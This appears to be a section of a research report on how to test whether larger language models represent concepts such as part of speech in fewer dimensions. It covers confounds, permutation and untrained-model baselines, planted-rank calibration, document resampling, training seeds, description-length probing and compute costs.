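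The experiment used only one model size, so the result doesn't show how the language subspace would scale. If the subspace filled 256 of 512 dimensions, it might still fill only 256 in a model with a width of 4,096, or about 6% of the width. It might instead fill half the width of the larger model, or 2,048 dimensions. Only an experiment with several widths could distinguish these possibilities.

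### Which trends hold up

The table compares the main trends with the confounds.

| Trend with size | Confounds the design avoids | Confounds that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Average intrinsic dimension stays near 10 in Pythia | Probe settings, tokenisation, training data, choice of a single layer | Depth grows with width; TwoNN gives low estimates in high dimensions |
| Components for 99% of the variance rise in proportion to width in Pythia | The same | Depth grows with width; very weak directions may dominate the count |
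| Effective rank of MLP layers rises with their inner width | Training data, tokenisation, depth | Only models with up to 250 million parameters |
| Final intrinsic dimension is lower in larger models | Probe settings | Choice of layer, training data, tokenisation, knowledge of the answers |
| Reasoning subspace levels off at 8–10 dimensions | Different concepts or texts | Limit of 17, training data, tokenisation, knowledge of the concepts |
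| Effective rank of compressed texts rises while its share of the width falls | Differences between families, since it occurs in both Qwen and Llama | Depth, training settings, quality of the compression |

The best-supported trend is that linear measures of overall variation grow with width, because it appears both within Pythia and in models that differ only in MLP width. The finding that intrinsic dimension stays level as models grow is also fairly well supported, since Joshi and colleagues found no clear dependence on size in a much more varied set of models. This doesn't rule out smaller changes at particular layers, such as the higher peak Cheng and colleagues reported.

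Neither trend shows whether larger models represent a particular concept in fewer dimensions. Testing that would require measuring the decoding or causal dimension of the same concept in models from one family, with enough examples for the widest model, and none of these studies did so. Ghosh and Jiang's finding that one direction can detect concreteness in models with up to 20 billion parameters doesn't answer the question, because a linear probe for a yes-or-no label uses one direction whatever the model's size.

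## Checks that a comparison between models needs

To test whether a larger model uses fewer dimensions for part of speech than a smaller one, a researcher could sensibly compare Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, which have the same tokeniser and widths of 512 and 1,024. There is no agreed standard for the evidence such a claim needs. The closest is *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which, under a standard analysis, a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. The paper argues that researchers should state what they are estimating, report the uncertainty, and test the result against alternatives such as a network with random weights. It covers interpretability in general and doesn't mention dimension counts.

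Published work also supports splitting the data by purpose, permuting the labels for the whole search, resampling by group, and reporting full-width scores. Three more checks follow from the ways these estimates go wrong: planting a concept of known rank, repeating the comparison at equal widths, and reporting an interval for the number of dimensions.

### Stating the claim in advance

"Uses fewer dimensions" could refer to several quantities, so the researcher has to pick one. A testable version of the claim might be that the smallest $k$ at which a rank-$k$ linear probe comes within 0.02 of its full-width accuracy is lower in Pythia 410M than in Pythia 70M. With the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, this $k$ could be anything up to 44.

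Before seeing any results, the researcher should write down the claim to be tested, the texts, the values of $k$ to try, the rule for choosing a layer and the measure of accuracy. A method that removes directions also needs a rule for measuring angles and a rule for when to stop. The plan should include a fixed accuracy target as well as a relative tolerance, because a relative tolerance requires higher accuracy from the better model. If the two criteria give different answers about which model needs fewer dimensions, the claim holds under only one of them.

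Every model should then go through the same procedure. An earlier version of Vicidomini's comparison of 14 models used a mixture of two datasets for Qwen2.5 1.5B and one dataset for the others. The mixture more than tripled that model's gap between a single axis and a full probe. Vicidomini found the mistake by remeasuring all the models with one command.

Jin and colleagues add that researchers should say how they used the test data. According to their research log, they had already scored 1,865 configurations on the official test sets of their video and image study. They had no untouched test data left, so they kept those scores out of their main results.

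### Keeping choices out of the test data

The researcher needs separate data for finding the subspace, training a probe inside it, and testing that probe, as Naowarat and colleagues had. With a rank-limited probe, the researcher keeps the projection, discards the classifier trained with it, and trains a new classifier on other sentences.

In one experiment, Jin and colleagues divided 1,600 images into three parts. They used about 800 to find the directions to remove, about 490 to train a new probe and about 310 to score it once. They kept all images from the same source video in the same part. With text, the equivalent is to keep all the words from a document in the same part.

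The choice of layer also has to come from the training data. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of correct answers inside diffusion language models, reports the highest AUC over all layers and acknowledges that it chose the layer using the same scores. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and more so in deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. Pythia 70M has 6 layers and Pythia 410M has 24. If all the layers were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 0.03, the best score would be too high by about 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.06 in the larger one. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so the real difference would be smaller. The extra bias would raise the larger model's target under a relative tolerance, and possibly its estimated dimension too.

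Researchers should search for the strength of the penalty on large weights in the same way for each model, though the value they choose can differ. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) tried nine strengths from 0.001 to 100,000 and repeated the search each time they changed the inputs to their regression. A researcher who varies $k$ should likewise repeat the search for each value of $k$.

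### Whether there is a signal to count

Comparing dimensions makes sense only if the full-width probe finds a real signal in both models. Vicidomini tested this for truth by repeating the whole search with permuted labels. In each of 45 pairs of sentences, chance decided which sentence counted as true. Vicidomini then reran the analysis, including the search over 29 layers, and recorded the best held-out AUC. If $b$ of $B$ permuted runs do at least as well as the real one, the $p$-value is

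$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

None of the 200 permuted runs reached the real AUC of 0.938, so $p$ was 1/201, or about 0.005. The permuted runs averaged 0.588, and 5% of them exceeded about 0.664. An AUC of 0.6 from this search would therefore have been very weak evidence, even though guessing gives 0.5.

Permuted labels are less useful as a baseline for the dimension. Under a tolerance rule, the estimate tends to be 1 for any labels the probe can't predict, including permuted ones. Permuted labels are more informative for methods that count directions one by one, such as INLP, because every direction counted with them is a false positive. The researcher can check whether such false positives are more common in the wider model.

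Comparing a model with untrained copies can be a stricter test than comparing it with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports results from linear probes for the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews, run on BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and is preserved by random layers.

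To check the planned claim, the researcher should estimate the dimension in untrained copies of both Pythia models. If the untrained 410M model also needs fewer dimensions than the untrained 70M model, by a similar margin, the difference between the trained models probably comes from the architecture rather than from what they learned. A control task would show how much each probe can memorise.

Naowarat and colleagues caution that their scores aren't directly comparable between models, because the scores depend on how well a probe does on each model's full activations. They advise taking that baseline into account. The simplest way is to report it next to the dimension, as in "7 dimensions, 0.95 at full width". They also found that poorly represented concepts often have low leakage, which a reader could mistake for a compact representation.

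### Planting a concept of known rank

The method itself might return lower numbers at a width of 1,024 than at 512. To find out, the researcher can add an artificial concept with the same rank to both models' activations:

1. Give every word in the data $r$ random numbers, independent of one another and of the text, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Call this list $z$.
2. Choose $r$ perpendicular directions at random in activation space, and make them the columns of a $d \times r$ matrix $Q$.
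3. Add the concept to each activation $h$ with strength $s$:
$$h' = h + s\,Qz$$
4. Adjust $s$ on validation data until a full-width probe predicts $z$ with the same $R^2$ in both models.
5. Run the whole search on $h'$, with $z$ as the label, and compare the answer with $r$.
6. Repeat with other ranks, strengths and random directions.

Step 4 matters because the same $s$ could produce a strong signal in one model and a weak one in the other, and a fixed tolerance below the full-width $R^2$ allows a larger fractional loss when the signal is weak. If the $r$ numbers are equally easy to predict, a linear probe limited to $k$ directions reaches at most $k/r$ of the full-width $R^2$. If $r$ is 8 and the full-width $R^2$ is 0.8, seven directions give at most 0.70 and eight give 0.80, so a tolerance of 0.05 should return 8. If the full-width $R^2$ is 0.3, seven directions can give 0.26, and the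 same tolerance should return 7.

If the search returned 8 dimensions for Pythia 70M and 6 for Pythia 410M when both had the same planted concept, a similar difference for part of speech would not be evidence that the larger model represents part of speech more compactly.

Planting the concept in real activations is a harder test than Jin and colleagues' simulations because it keeps the model's own correlations and very large coordinates.

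*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a similar check in testing whether language models can report changes that researchers make to their activations. It includes a model fine-tuned to report such changes, because a model's failure to report one means little if the test couldn't have registered a correct report. The fine-tuned model answered correctly in all 100 trials with a change and all 100 without one.

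The planted concept is linear, so this calibration doesn't show how the method handles a curved representation, such as weekdays arranged in a circle. A researcher who expects a curve could plant one by replacing $z$ with points on a circle.

### Changing the coordinates and the width

An erasure count can change when a researcher stretches the coordinates. Jin and colleagues also ran their stretching test on the video model, standardising each coordinate after the stretch, as many researchers do before training a probe. The table shows the average AUC of a new probe after ten rounds of removal.

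| Greatest stretch ÷ least stretch | AUC after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 (no stretching) | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.666 |
| 5 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.791 |

Even a ratio of 2 produced an increase (95% interval 0.008 to 0.134), so standardising the coordinates doesn't solve the problem. The researcher can apply several such stretches to both Pythia models and check whether the larger one still needs fewer dimensions. An unpenalised rank-limited probe should give the same result each time, apart from small differences in training. If the order of the models changes, the researcher should state that the claim holds only in the models' original coordinates.

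The wider model also gives the probe more coordinates. Shen and colleagues had a similar problem when they predicted a speech model's activations from several groups of features. They measured each group's contribution by how much worse the prediction became without it. Their word features had 100 dimensions and their acoustic features had 25, so they used PCA to shrink the word features. The word features' contribution fell to about 57% of its original value with 25 dimensions and about 29% with 10, so much of their apparent importance had come from their number of dimensions.

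The researcher can adapt this control by reducing Pythia 410M's activations from 1,024 coordinates to 512 and repeating the search. The reduction could use PCA, which keeps the directions with the most variance, or a random projection, which treats all directions alike. Either could discard information about part of speech, so the researcher should also report the probe's score on all 512 coordinates. Repeating the original comparison with twice as many examples for the wider model would also be useful, because both probes would then have the same number of examples per coordinate.

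*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* adjusts for width by comparing each concept subspace with random subspaces of the same rank. It measures the share of the gradients' squared length that falls inside each subspace, where the gradients describe how the prediction error responds to small changes in the activations. In a model of width $d$, a random subspace of rank $k$ contains a share of $k/d$ on average. For 16 dimensions, that is 3.1% at a width of 512 and 1.6% at 1,024. If a 16-dimensional concept subspace contained 6.2% in both models, it would hold twice the random share in the smaller model and four times in the larger one. Probe accuracy has no such formula, so a researcher would have to train probes on random subspaces to get a baseline.

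### Putting an interval on the estimate

Words from the same document resemble one another, so the researcher should resample whole documents. Jin and colleagues similarly resampled whole source videos 1,000 times. The researcher should resample each part of the data separately, because otherwise a copy of a training document could end up in the test set and inflate the score. Using the same resampled documents for both models makes the comparison more precise.

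Each resample gives a whole number for each model. The result might look like this:

| Dimensions | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0% | 5% | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| Pythia 410M | 15% | 50% | 30% | 5% | 0% |

The 95% intervals are 6 to 9 and 5 to 8 dimensions. They overlap, but the larger model might still need fewer dimensions in nearly every resample, so the researcher should also report an interval for the difference. The search also has to try every whole number in this range, because a sweep over 4, 8 and 16 couldn't detect a difference of one or two dimensions.

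Resampling can shift estimates of dimension, because they depend on the amount of data and a resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct documents. If the resampled estimates centre on a different number from the original estimate, the interval is unreliable.

A rank-limited probe can also find different subspaces from different random starting weights, so the researcher should repeat the search with several probe seeds. These repeats show how much the probe's result varies, but each Pythia model comes from a single training run, and training either one again could give a different dimension.

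van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released models that make it possible to measure this variability. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds each, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. The seeds changed the starting weights and the order of the training data. Most runs developed in much the same way, but two of the ten 410M runs had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A researcher with only one of those two runs could have mistaken the effects of unstable training for an effect of size.

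Few other collections of this kind exist. Van der Wal and colleagues mention MultiBERTs, which has 25 training runs of BERT but only one size, and a set of ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that isn't public. For most large models, researchers can't measure the variation between training runs.

### How many models a trend needs

A researcher might measure models of several sizes and find that the estimated dimension falls with each increase in size. If size had no effect, all $n!$ orders of the estimates from $n$ models would be equally likely. Two of these orders are perfect trends, one rising and one falling, so the exact two-sided $p$-value for a perfect trend is $2/n!$.

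| Models | Possible orders | Two-sided $p$ | One-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 24 | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| 5 | 120 | 1/60 | 1/120 |

A perfect trend across three models is weak evidence, however large the differences. A two-sided test needs at least five models to give a $p$-value below 0.05, and the one-sided values apply only if the researcher predicted a fall before seeing the data. With five models, the trend also has to be perfect, because a single pair of neighbouring models in the wrong order raises the two-sided $p$-value from 1/60 to 1/12. Ties weaken the evidence too, and they are common when the estimates are small whole numbers.

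Training each model with several seeds helps test whether two sizes differ. Suppose a researcher has ten runs each of Pythia 70M and 410M, and every 410M run needs fewer dimensions than every 70M run. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten, so the two-sided $p$-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.00001. This would be strong evidence that the two sizes differ, but not that dimension keeps falling in larger models. The 410M model is also deeper, so the difference might not come from its width. The 14M, 31M and 70M models all have six layers, so they isolate width better, but with one run of each, even a perfect trend has a two-sided $p$-value of 1/3.

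### Description length instead of a threshold

Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, doesn't need an accuracy threshold. Imagine that two people have the same activations but only one has the labels. That person could send the labels by describing a probe and then correcting its mistakes. The codelength is the total number of bits this takes:

$$\text{codelength} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[\sum_i -\log_2 P(y_i \mid h_i, \theta)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

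Here $h_i$ is an activation, $y_i$ is its label, and $\theta$ holds the probe's weights. The first term is the code length needed to correct the probe's predictions. The second is the code length needed to describe the weights, measured by how far their distribution $p$ is from a default distribution $q$ that favours weights near zero. A probe that memorises arbitrary labels makes few mistakes but needs many precise weights, so its total code length is long.

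van der Wal and colleagues used this method to compare model sizes on seven tasks. They let the probe learn how to combine all the layers, which avoids having to choose one. They then divided each codelength by the codelength for the same model before training. For grammatical tasks such as part of speech, this ratio ended up similar at every size. For tasks involving meaning, such as sentiment and recognising names, it was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the 160M and 410M models than in the three smaller ones.

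Information about meaning was easier to extract from the larger models, but this doesn't show that they used fewer dimensions. A probe can have a long codelength because it needs many directions, needs one direction with very precise weights, or makes many mistakes. Width can also affect the result, since a probe on a wider model has more weights to describe. Dividing by the untrained model's codelength corrects for at least some of this effect.

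The researcher could compute the codelength for each $k$ and choose the $k$ with the shortest. The choice then depends on the sample size instead of a tolerance. Suppose a fifth dimension saves 0.02 bits per word and takes 300 bits to describe. With 10,000 words it saves only 200 bits, so four dimensions give a shorter codelength. With 100,000 words it saves 2,000 bits, so five dimensions give a shorter codelength, even if the fifth dimension's weights then take somewhat more than 300 bits to describe. A comparison between two models therefore needs the same number of examples for both.

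### What the protocol costs

Most of these checks reuse saved activations. For 50,000 words, the activations from every layer of Pythia 70M and 410M take up about 2.8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Choosing among 30 layers and nine penalties takes 270 probe fits. Trying 12 values of $k$ with nine penalties in both models takes another 216, so one complete search needs 486 fits. A modest version of the protocol might repeat it as follows:

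| Check | Complete searches |
|---|---|
| Real labels, with five probe seeds | 5 |
| Permuted labels | 20 |
| Untrained copies | 20 |
| Planted concepts, four ranks with five sets of directions each | 20 |
| Changes of coordinates | 5 |
| Equal widths | 5 |
| Resampled documents | 100 |
| Total | 175 |

That makes about 85,000 fits, which would take about a day on one processor at one second per fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 permutations are just enough for a $p$-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible value is 1/21. Using 200 permutations and 1,000 resamples would take about a week. Running the 20-permutation version on all 50 PolyPythias models would take about three weeks, though the work is easy to divide among processors.

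Measuring causal dimension takes more compute because every swap requires running the rest of the model. Training seeds take by far the most compute when they don't already exist, because each one requires training a language model from scratch.

A researcher who can't run all 175 searches should start with the 20 for the planted concepts. If the method gives different estimates for the same planted rank at the two widths, the researcher needs to fix the method before running the other searches.
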